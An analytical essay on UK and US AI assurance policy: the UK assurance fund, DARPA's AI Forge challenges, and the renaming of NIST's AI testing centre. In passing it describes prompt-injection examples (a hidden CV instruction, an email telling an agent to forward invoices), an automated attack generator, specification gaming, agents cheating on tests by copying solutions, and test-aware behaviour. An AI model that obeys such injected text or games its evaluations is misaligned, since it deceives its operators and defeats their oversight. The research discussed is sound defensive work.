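In September 2025 the UK Government published its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, meaning checks by somebody other than the company that makes or uses the AI system. Officials had found that buyers couldn't judge the quality of auditors, that auditors lacked skilled staff and access to the systems they were checking, and that private investors had weak incentives to pay for new methods. The Government's £11 million fund was meant to address the lack of private investment.

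The fund is for new ways to identify and address risks from "high-capability AI systems". The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods as eligible, with a focus on the eight sectors in Britain's industrial strategy. The roadmap says that AI matching people at most mental work is increasingly likely in the near future and would bring new risks. That is part of the case for the fund as a way to reduce risk, but the roadmap also considers using the fund for pilots at the government's AI Adoption Hubs, and the OECD files it under "Support for AI diffusion in firms".

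The largest related award went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, for the Centre for AI Measurement. According to DSIT's award notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL will develop tests and performance measures, particularly for highly capable systems, and help firms check that new assurance products work. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying in a companion notice that there was no reasonable alternative supplier for technical reasons.

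A measurement laboratory suits this work because a buyer can't compare two auditors' results if they test the same chatbot with different questions and different definitions of an error. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises more "repeatable and comparable" methods. Narayan, the AI minister, said in NPL's announcement that the centre would "help speed up the adoption of AI" in the long term.

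It is unclear whether the centre's contract comes out of the £11 million fund. If it does, only about £500,000 before tax remains for anyone else. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, called it a "central pillar". But DSIT listed the fund and the centre separately in its January 2026 review, and still promised a first round of applications that spring.

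That round seems to have been delayed. The trade association techUK organised a meeting for 28 September 2026, partly to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The meeting notice, *One year on* (2026), lists the centre as the fund's only product, with no grants to individual projects and no test results. The centre's contract was then six months old.

### Assurance in the 2026 adoption package

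The government returned to assurance at its AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026. Independent "AI Champions", appointed by ministers for the main industries, published plans to get more firms using AI. techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026) reports that they found a common set of barriers: skills shortages, weak leadership, uncertainty about governance and assurance, poor access to data, and difficulty turning pilots into everyday use.

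This gives the adoption rationale some support from people in the industries concerned. It also shows a limit to what assurance can achieve, because a factory with nobody who can run an AI system won't benefit much from a certificate that the system works. A quarter of British firms used at least one AI technology before the country had a recognised assurance profession.

At the summit, ministers launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium under BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes the aim as making AI assurance a recognised profession, which would help Britain benefit from responsible adoption. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that auditors need and map the information they need from clients. Certification of individual auditors may follow. All three tasks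 were still in progress in September. techUK, a consortium partner with an interest in its success, mentioned £100 million for a programme that helps businesses adopt AI but gave no budget for the consortium.

The summit also produced an AI Economics Institute to study how firms adopt AI and what effect it has. If the institute asked why some firms buy a tool and others don't, it could supply the evidence that the assurance policy lacks.

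### Testing a hiring tool

Software that screens job applicants is a good test case for AI assurance. Employers worry that it could discriminate. The government published guidance on AI in recruitment in 2024, and its Fairness Innovation Challenge gave more than £500,000 to four teams developing ways to audit AI for bias, including in recruitment.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants a tool that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. The supplier hires an auditor, who runs 2,000 old applications through the tool, half from men and half from women. It shortlists 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so a woman's chance of selection is 0.7 times a man's. This alone doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may have had different experience. The auditor therefore resubmits the CVs with only the names changed. If "James" scores higher than "Emily" with an identical history, the name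 is affecting the score.

The auditor can also test the tool's robustness, for example by hiding an instruction in a CV to rank the applicant first. Showing that the tool picks good employees is harder. The chain knows how well its past recruits performed, but it never employed the people it rejected, so nobody can check whether the tool would have been right about them.

A good report shows the supermarket how one version of the tool treated particular groups in a particular set of applications. This is useful and might well persuade a hesitant personnel manager to buy the tool. But the manager still doesn't know whether the results will hold for the chain's own applicants, or after the supplier's next update. Many managers may not know to ask for such a report. In DSIT's research, 94% of those on the business side were familiar with performance testing, but only 62% with bias audits.

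The audit reveals very little about the frontier model that may be inside the product. A small supplier might send each CV to a model that a much larger company owns and runs, with its own instructions about what to look for. The auditor learns how the model scores CVs, but not whether it would help with a cyberattack or behave differently when it recognises a test. The supplier probably couldn't let the auditor examine the model's internal workings either. The hidden-instruction test comes closest to testing the model itself, because a weakness it finds might well affect other products that use the same model.

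Likewise, AISI could test the model for dangerous abilities for months without learning whether the supermarket's tool marks down women. Even if every hiring tool in Britain passed its audit, the country would be just as exposed to a frontier model that helped criminals. The UK Government drew much the same distinction in the roadmap, which described AISI's scope as security risks from advanced AI "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain".

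### When the supplier pays the auditor

The supplier in this example chose the auditor, paid the bill and can hire a different one next year. An auditor who fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the banks whose products they rated. DSIT's market study and roadmap didn't measure any such effect among British AI auditors, so the argument is plausible but rests only on incentives. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups had a related worry, and said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer.

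The usual reply is that somebody should check the auditors. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether organisations that test and certify are competent, impartial and consistent. Detailed standards also help, because an auditor who must use a set method has less room to be lenient. A professional register could penalise auditors personally, if those who signed off bad work lost their registration and therefore their livelihood.

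This reply would be stronger if the system existed. When the UK Government published the roadmap, none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and a well-managed company can still sell a biased hiring tool. Officials thought the market was too immature for widespread accreditation. They also thought it was too early to certify audit methods, because doing so might suggest that experts agreed on the methods when they didn't. They cited a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined included measures that could themselves lead to harm. An honest auditor who used one of those tools could still give a buyer false confidence.

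Officials therefore started with a voluntary code of ethics for the assurance profession. They left certification of AI products out of the roadmap and didn't propose that buyers or regulators choose the auditor, although that would address the conflict of interest more directly. A government that measures only adoption may not notice this weakness for years, because a lenient certificate can help sell as many hiring tools as a strict one until a rejected applicant takes an employer to court.

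## The US AI Action Plan and the AI Forge programme

The US government funds research on interpretability and AI control mainly so that soldiers and intelligence officers can use more AI, whereas British ministers left these subjects largely to an institute whose main job is reducing risk. The reasoning behind the US programme, AI Forge, comes from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

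### Why the Action Plan calls for safety research

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and groups its proposals for winning it under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It lists research on interpretability, control and robustness under innovation, alongside removing regulation and encouraging open-source AI, rather than under diplomacy and security, the section that covers biosecurity and the evaluation of national security risks from frontier models.

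The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, argues for the research in a single paragraph. Developers know broadly how large language models work but often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so the behaviour of any one system is hard to predict. That makes advanced AI difficult to use in the military and other settings where mistakes can kill people. Breakthroughs on these problems could let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in high-stakes national security work.

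This argument describes a real causal link between research and adoption, and involves a specific customer, unlike the general claim that "safety is good for growth". Suppose a ship's computer warns that an approaching object is a missile. The officer on duty has less than a minute to respond and cannot tell whether the program is reacting to the object's speed or to a radar fault. A navy that expects this problem may well leave the program switched off, and research that revealed the reason for the warning could persuade it to use the program.

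The argument that better interpretability would increase AI use is weakest in assuming that people hold back from systems they don't understand. Some do, but others trust the system and fire the weapon. Better interpretability would make their use of AI safer without increasing it. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House blamed slow adoption in sectors such as health care partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and recommended a "try-first" culture. For those sectors, it proposed supervised trials, national standards and measurements of how much AI raises productivity. It proposed fundamental research mainly for defence.

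The White House recommended three actions on AI interpretability, control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, would lead a new programme. Agencies would also organise a hackathon in which academics tested AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. Finally, the subject would be a priority in a new national plan for AI research. *Emerging Technology*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had similarly urged the government to make AI assurance and security research priorities in both the Action Plan and the research plan.

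Nothing in the paragraph concerns AI escaping human control. *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), still counts the proposal among policies that "mitigate risks from AI systems". That is a reasonable view of what the research might achieve, but the White House gave a different reason for funding it.

### Long-term risk and the missing research plan

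In the Biden administration's research plan of May 2023, the National Science and Technology Council directly addressed long-term risk. It warned of existential risk and of AI becoming so entangled in daily life that it caused social or environmental problems nobody could foresee. It also described "specification gaming", in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its camera sees no dirt might learn to cover the camera.

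The Council also wanted interpretability for a different purpose from the Action Plan's. It discussed the subject mainly in a chapter on ethics and society, where the aim was for people to make sense of a system's behaviour in the setting where they encountered it. Those people might be patients or loan applicants, whereas in the Action Plan the people who need explanations are the system's operators. The Council wanted research into communication as well as computing, because people overestimate how well others understand them.

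The Action Plan is a list of policies rather than a research agenda, so the fact that this passage doesn't mention existential risk is weak evidence of what the government will fund. The promised successor to the 2023 plan would be much better evidence, but it doesn't seem to have been published. In August 2026, The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* referred to the AI plan that the White House science office "still owes". In October, the White House announced a package of science initiatives, but apparently no plan for AI research.

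Agencies have since had broader instructions. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) covered a September 2025 memo in which the budget director, Russell Vought, and the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, told agencies what to emphasise in their research budgets for fiscal year 2027. They put AI and quantum computing first and cited competition as the reason: "American dominance is not guaranteed". The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) followed in August 2026 and lists 15 critical areas of technology, by The Next Web's count, including AI and autonomy. Both documents cover many technologies, so neither can serve as a plan for AI research. The government has therefore neither repeated nor replaced its 2023 statement on existential risk in a document of the same kind.

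### From a workshop to university projects

DARPA developed AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the federal centre that tests AI models. In January 2026 they brought together eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. This group agreed on the most important unsolved problems. DARPA's list of participants doesn't include the university researchers who would have to solve them.

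On 1 June DARPA published the results as 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, AI control and robustness against deliberate attack. It plans to revise them every six months. The same day, it asked each university for one response describing its relevant expertise, and by late June nearly 130 had replied. DARPA took this as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. But universities have little reason to ignore an eight-page form that could lead to a grant, so the replies are better evidence of many potential applicants than of urgent demand.

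In its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected several projects a year, each costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher" and lasting up to a year. It stated that the request was not a formal solicitation. The first round had a lower limit of $1.5 million for a project's total budget, including salaries and overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Applicants estimated their computing needs separately.

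Each university could submit one five-page proposal on one challenge. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. A governing council chooses teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Riverside Research, which administers the scheme, then negotiates the contracts. After 12 months the teams demonstrate their results to the council. They should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so that companies and agencies outside the programme could use it.

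GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors. All but the NSF and the federal testing centre are military or intelligence bodies, such as the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command. This closely fits the Action Plan's reasoning. A programme designed to get AI into hospitals would presumably have a health agency as a sponsor.

It is unclear whether any university has received money yet. In August 2026 the programme's website showed no active projects or published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge* later listed the first round as closed, and the organisers promised a schedule for the next one on 23 October. AI Forge has produced a research agenda and a list of willing universities, but no known findings.

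Much of the Action Plan was at a similar stage. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) examined the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August. The government had completed an administrative step for seven of them and partly carried out 54, while nine were in progress and 33 could not be verified from public records. The think tank found the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

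### The fifteen challenges

The table gives the aim of each challenge in the first round, based on the guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge*.

| Interpretability | AI control | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour | Make models follow an operator's intent and ask for help when unsure | Withstand tampered training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Keep a reliable record of where a system's parts came from | Resist attackers who learn from repeated attempts |
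| Produce accurate explanations automatically | Keep AI agents within set limits | Keep a group of agents working after an attacker has taken over some of them |
| Explain why an agent took a series of actions | Correct an agent that departs from its operator's intent | Protect systems that go on learning while in use |
| Judge scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts | Predict from tests how an agent will perform in use | Measure resistance to attack credibly |

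DARPA defines AI control as ways of building systems that "reliably execute human intent". Most researchers would call some of that alignment. The first control challenge is about getting a model to pursue the right aims, while the third is control in the narrower sense, because DARPA tells researchers to assume the agent may not be trustworthy.

For the second round, the organisers have cut the list to nine challenges and added assurance as a fourth research area, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One assurance challenge is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. The other is to maintain evidence that a system is fit for a particular mission as conditions change. The first round already covered these subjects, under interpretability and control respectively, so the change is partly a regrouping, but it gives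 more prominence to evidence that an official could use when deciding whether to deploy a system. DARPA's page for the programme still names only the original three areas.

### Finding the causes of a model's behaviour

The first interpretability challenge is to move from correlation to cause. DARPA says many current methods show only that some feature "mattered" to a decision, which isn't enough for an operator who has to know what the system will do next.

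Suppose a model sorts aerial photographs into military and civilian vehicles, and labels 90% of one batch "military". Researchers notice that a particular pattern of activity inside the model appears in nearly all of those cases. The pattern may be producing the label, or it may merely accompany whatever does. To find out, the researchers run the same photographs again with the pattern suppressed and everything else unchanged, and calculate:

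effect = P("military" | pattern active) − P("military" | pattern suppressed)

If suppressing the pattern cuts the share of photographs labelled "military" from 90% to 20%, the pattern is responsible for most of those labels. If the share falls only to 88%, the pattern appears to contribute little. This doesn't prove the pattern is unimportant, because a large model may have several ways of reaching the same answer, and another may take over when researchers suppress the first.

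DARPA also wants to know how such a mechanism will behave under stress. If the pattern responds to mud rather than to guns or armour, the researchers can predict that the model will miss a clean tank in a desert, and test this on new photographs before anyone relies on the model there. A commander might then restrict the model to muddy places or reject it, so good interpretability research can reduce adoption as well as increase it.

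The third interpretability challenge is to produce explanations automatically. DARPA warns applicants that this could create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and a dangerous degree of trust, and it requires continuous checks that the explanations are accurate. A funder that cared only about adoption would not need these checks, because a convincing false explanation would work as well as a true one. DARPA wants officials to use more AI, but with "justified confidence".

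A year and $1.5 million is not much for what DARPA calls "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior". A team could reasonably hope to show that a method works on one model and a few tasks.

### Tests that predict behaviour in use

The last control challenge concerns evaluation. DARPA argues that scores on today's standard tests don't credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world. The tests leave out much of the complexity of actual operations, and they are weakened by test awareness, which the German team in Britain's Alignment Project is studying.

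In a hypothetical example, an army is choosing between two agents that plan supply routes. In the laboratory, agent A completes 95% of its tasks and agent B 90%, so the army buys A. In field exercises, with broken radios and roads missing from the map, A completes 60% and B 85%. The laboratory scores were accurate but ranked the agents in the wrong order for field use. DARPA wants an evaluation that would have led the army to buy B.

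Average scores can also hide the failures that matter most. An agent that takes a slow road on 50 of 1,000 trips scores worse than one whose only mistake is sending a convoy into a minefield. DARPA therefore asks for ways to estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures", and for tests of whether agents deceive or their goals drift over time.

Such tests would serve the risk rationale just as well. An official worried about loss of control also needs to know whether good behaviour in a test will continue outside it, and cares more about the worst case than the average. The two rationales differ in which failures the tests would cover. A military buyer will want to test the agent on supply routes and intelligence reports, and may have no reason to check whether the underlying model could help a member of the public make a pathogen. None of the 15 challenges addresses that kind of misuse.

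### A decision already made

DARPA favours deployment more openly in the robustness challenge on systems that keep learning while in use. Most AI models stay fixed after training until their developer updates them. A system that keeps learning could adapt during a battle, for instance if an enemy changed the appearance of its drones. But the enemy could also feed the system misleading data over several weeks to teach it to ignore those drones.

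DARPA holds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to solve the security problems. It may be right, since a system that can't adapt is also dangerous. But the comparison depends on how much risk will remain after researchers have done their best, which nobody can know yet. A team that concluded after a year that the armed forces should stick with fixed models would be disagreeing with a premise of its grant. A funder mainly concerned with reducing risk would be more likely to leave that question open.

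### Misaligned goals and more capable systems

The Action Plan justifies the research as a way to increase the use of AI, but DARPA describes the control problem in terms familiar to alignment researchers. In its guide, DARPA tells applicants that many AI failures are "failures of intent". Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing, which causes the specification gaming that the 2023 planners listed among long-term risks. Sometimes a system learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA treats both as practical obstacles to using AI now.

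It also covers longer-term risks. It lists "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent" as one reason to limit what agents can do, and includes the possibility of an AI scientist that goes rogue. The control research is partly meant to lay the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". One challenge in the second round is to control AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. These are frontier risks, and most of this could have appeared in the British call for the Alignment Project.

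Some people concerned with alignment have therefore welcomed AI Forge. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, calls the programme's work a crucial step towards getting alignment research "deployed into government and military applications". The post reproduces a letter in which Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, describes the 15 challenges as "the most pressing technical hurdles in advanced AI adoption today". Marge and the people who posted his letter evidently support the same projects for different reasons.

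The overlap has limits. DARPA wants to protect missions and the people who carry them out, but AI Forge gives nobody the power to keep a frontier model off the market if a project finds that it has hidden aims. The armed forces may also use AI more often, and in more dangerous work, if it becomes more dependable. Suppose an agent makes a grave mistake once in 1,000 missions. If research halves that rate and reassured commanders then use the agent on 3,000 missions instead of 1,000, they should expect 1.5 grave mistakes instead of one. Whether that is worse overall depends on how often human planners would have made the same mistakes.

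### Adoption without a commercial payoff

DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), says companies have neglected the problems the programme targets because solving them has no immediate commercial use. Yet the programme's hypothesis is that research on these problems "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the research would lead more firms to buy AI, the companies that sell AI should be keen to pay for it.

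Both claims could be true of the armed forces. A military agency may need an AI system that works with classified data, withstands determined attackers and passes strict certification. Few other customers need all of this, so a company may not recover the cost of developing such a system, but the agency can't use AI without it. If private investors won't fund the work for that reason, public funding would increase adoption.

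The claims are harder to reconcile for industry, but there are two ways to do it. First, research with no immediate payoff may have one in ten years, which is longer than many investors will wait. Second, a good testing method would help every AI company, including those that paid nothing towards it, so each has a reason to let its rivals pay. This is presumably why DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", and it would also explain DARPA's preference for open-source licences.

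Even so, some of the 15 problems probably have a commercial payoff. Firms that sell AI agents, and their customers, would like the agents to stop deleting files. DARPA tells AI companies that the programme will let them draw on "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent", which suggests that they would benefit. The case for public money is strongest for problems that mainly the military has, such as groups of agents that must keep working after an enemy has captured some of them. But solving those problems will do little to increase adoption in ordinary businesses. It is less clear that public money would lead to extra research on the problems that matter most to civilian firms, such as making agents more reliable, because AI companies would probably do some of that work anyway.

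DARPA presents the effect on adoption as a hypothesis. The NSF calls it a "principle" on which the programme is based on its AI Forge page, although it used DARPA's wording in its launch statement. Neither agency offers evidence for it in those texts. DARPA says it will judge success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and trustworthy benchmarks. It could achieve all of these without any change in how much people use AI. To test the hypothesis, DARPA would have to find out whether agencies deployed systems they had previously turned down, and whether the new research was the reason.

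### Cuts to the National Science Foundation

One objection to the Action Plan is that the White House was asking the NSF to do more on AI while trying to shrink the agency. Shortly before publishing the plan, the administration sent Congress a 2026 budget request that proposed cutting the NSF's funding by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but universities had to decide how many doctoral students to admit without knowing what the agency's budget would be.

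The administration's defenders can point out that AI was relatively protected. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025) reported that the NSF responded to the plan by promising new money for its AI research institutes and the next phase of a scheme that gives academics access to computing power and data. According to the Wilson Center, that scheme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

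For AI Forge, the objection is mainly about the supply of researchers. A 12-month project needs people who already know the field, because a year is too short to train an interpretability specialist and get results from them. Those people usually trained on longer grants, many from the NSF and often in subjects that don't count as AI, such as mathematics or statistics. DARPA can fill its first few rounds from the present supply, which the nearly 130 replies suggest is good. If the NSF's general funding fell sharply, the shortage would appear several years later, when the students universities had not admitted would have been ready to apply.

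## The US federal centre for testing AI models

The federal centre that helped DARPA and the NSF plan AI Forge is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its staff test AI models and write guidance on how others should test them. The centre has had three names since 2023, beginning with the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Each name suggests a different reason for funding the centre, so its history is a good test of whether a new reason changes the work.

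### What changed in the mission

The original institute was meant mainly to reduce risk. EA Crux Project, an online reference work, describes it as a hub for "AI safety research, evaluation, and standard-setting", created amid growing awareness of potentially catastrophic risks. But NIST also argued that safety would increase adoption. Longterm Wiki quotes its guiding principle as "safety breeds trust, trust enables adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation".

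Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement kept "safety" in the centre's name and left its responsibilities largely the same. The name Lutnick later announced did not include the word.

It is missing from the current mission statement as well. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, with six tasks:

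1. Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks.
3. Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws, back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
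5. Develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
6. Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure American dominance of international standards.

These are the tasks that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the 2025 announcement, which SSTI reproduced, named a particular NIST laboratory as a partner, while the current text refers to "NIST staff". The 2026 renaming therefore left the mandate essentially unchanged. The mandate had changed in 2025, when Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements, the guidance and the tests for dangerous abilities but put much more weight on competing with China and resisting foreign regulation.

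The second task also limits the tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate today that a model writes working malware, but can't demonstrate in the same way that a future system will escape human control. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, so the listed risks don't include an American model deceiving its operators. The words "such as" leave the centre some room to study that risk.

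Only one of the six tasks mentions adoption, and it refers to the possible adoption of foreign AI systems. The mission statement is therefore closer to the security rationale than to the adoption rationale. The centre's leaders described their priorities differently in a March 2026 briefing for NIST's advisory committee. The first of their five aims was to "support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy", and the second was to make the world more receptive to American AI (NIST, 2026).

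Some supporters of the original institute weren't worried. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, writing for the same organisation). The centre's output since then mostly supports his claim of continuity in the testing itself, but gives less support to it on whom the tests are for.

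### The work under each name

The table gives examples from NIST's own lists and from FedScoop, a news site about government technology.

| Type of work | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Joint test of an unreleased model with Britain's institute | Assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Chemistry benchmark developed with Scale AI |
| AI agents | Experiments on hijacking | Automated search for attacks, and research on cheating | Practices for handling incidents in training and testing |
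| Draft guidance | Managing the risk of misuse | Running benchmark tests | Measuring uplift |

Several projects continued after the centre was renamed. The chemistry benchmark, DualChem, comes from a research agreement that the centre and the testing company Scale AI announced in February 2025. It was published in October 2026, after the centre had changed its name twice. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

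DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, the models did not follow the pattern Scale's researchers expected, which was to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit and answer those with low risk and high benefit. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale sells tests and would like to build more for the government, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed. But it kept the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

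The centre gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, which it had with three frontier developers by March 2026. NIST told its committee that under these agreements, developers give the centre privileged access before and after release. They also waive their terms of service so that staff can try to jailbreak the models, and the centre shares its results with the developers in confidence.

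The centre published its initial experiments on hijacking in January 2025, under its original name. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. For example, an assistant that opens an email containing the sentence "forward all invoices to this address" may obey it. The centre built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files so it could attack agents safely. It later added a program that produces many attacks, alters the ones that come closest to working and tries again. The effort the program needs to break a model measures robustness better than a fixed list of attacks does, because real attackers also learn from failure.

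NIST used the program to show "how much more vulnerable" Chinese models were than American ones. The comparison helps companies choose between them and helps American firms sell their products. These uses don't conflict if the comparison is fair, but the centre treats the two groups of developers differently. NIST lists assessments of several DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro, and of GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese company. American developers receive their results in confidence under their agreements. This is reasonable because publishing a flaw in an unreleased model could help attackers. But a buyer who reads only the published assessments will learn more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

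The research on cheating matters whichever reason a government has for funding it. An agent that is supposed to find a flaw in a program might instead search the web for somebody else's solution, and its score would then overstate its skill. A company could buy an agent that can't do the job, and a security official could overestimate how good the agent is at hacking. An official who discovered the cheating would also learn something important about the agent's behaviour, which is that it breaks the rules of a test when this raises its score.

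The centre's researchers are also interested in interpretability. One of NIST's open questions about measurement is when a model's reasoning and "hidden activations", the calculations inside it, can give more reliable results than its answers alone. That question would fit easily into AI Forge or Britain's Alignment Project.

The March briefing contained no budget or staff figures for the centre, so its steady flow of publications can't show whether the change of mission brought it more resources or fewer.

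### From a safety consortium to an adoption consortium

The centre has moved most clearly towards adoption in its outside partnerships. The AI Safety Institute's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations had more than 280 members by December 2024. In 2026, NIST announced that the consortium would "focus on AI innovation and adoption". The consortium has six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

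The purpose has changed more than the activities seem to have. The group still had a little over 290 members in March 2026, and its work on how to measure an AI system's errors can help with safety or sales. But it may change which errors it looks at first. NIST and the White House science office also arranged discussions in spring 2026 about what was stopping health care, finance and education from using AI. NIST wanted to turn the answers into a list of evaluation projects that would "lower barriers".

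Starting by asking people why they don't use AI is better than assuming that every evaluation will increase adoption. If hospitals say they lack staff or money, for example, the centre learns that evaluation is not the main problem. But this approach gives the centre little reason to study a danger that no potential customer mentions.

The centre's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, relates more directly to the use of AI. The centre will help evaluate AI for USAi, a government platform, during procurement. Officials could decide not to buy a product because it did poorly in an evaluation, and they would not need new legal powers to do so.

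### Measuring uplift

"Uplift" is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. In safety research it usually means help with causing harm. A high score on DualChem doesn't necessarily mean the model provides uplift, because a novice may be unable to use a correct answer, or may be able to find it in a textbook.

Researchers can measure uplift more directly with a randomised trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that such studies increasingly inform decisions about deploying frontier AI. In the simplest design, chance decides who may use the model, and everyone attempts the same task:

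uplift = P(success | with AI) − P(success | without AI)

Suppose 80 people with no training in chemistry attempt a harmless procedure that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. All of them can search the web, and half can also use the model. Ten of the 40 with the model succeed, against four of the 40 without it. The estimated uplift is 25% minus 10%, or 15 percentage points. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the model could have made no difference or more than tripled the success rate. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many participants.

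If the comparison group can use last year's model, the trial measures only what the new model adds. That helps in deciding whether to release the new model, but small increases across several models could add up to a large one that no single trial revealed.

In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about these measurements by 22 February 2027. The title of NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), doesn't mention harm, and the method can measure benefits just as well. When the centre signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026, NIST wrote of measuring "workforce or productivity uplift". The same trial, run with nurses writing up patients' notes instead of chemistry novices, would show whether a hospital should buy the product.

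### Calling AI "super intelligence"

The centre's third name comes from President Donald Trump, who thinks AI has a branding problem. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the idea to the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, when Trump said "I don't like anything that's artificial". He tried "supreme intelligence" that December, polled his followers on several alternatives in September 2026, and announced "super intelligence" at the United Nations three days after opening the poll.

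An executive order on 29 September then told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law allowed, and to "not acknowledge" the old terms. The stated reasons were the technology's promise and the "limitless opportunities" it would create. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quoted a Politico report that described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

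The order is meant to make people more accepting of the technology without changing it, so it skips the research that the adoption rationale depends on. Changing the name from "AI" to "SI" does not reduce the number of false diagnoses that a hospital's note-taking tool produces. If the new name did make people more trusting, they would trust bad tools more as well as good ones.

There is little reason to think the new name will make people more willing to use AI. Elon Musk promised to rename a company's AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on an earnings call, but both have reasons to please the president. A fair test would be to describe the same product to two random groups, changing only the name, and ask whether they would use it. The result could well disappoint the White House. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human,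 often when warning that such systems could be catastrophic.

Because of that older meaning, when the centre now writes about "SI agents", a reader can't tell whether it means a customer-service program or something that outperforms every scientist. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The centre published its draft on "SI-driven uplift" four days before that deadline.

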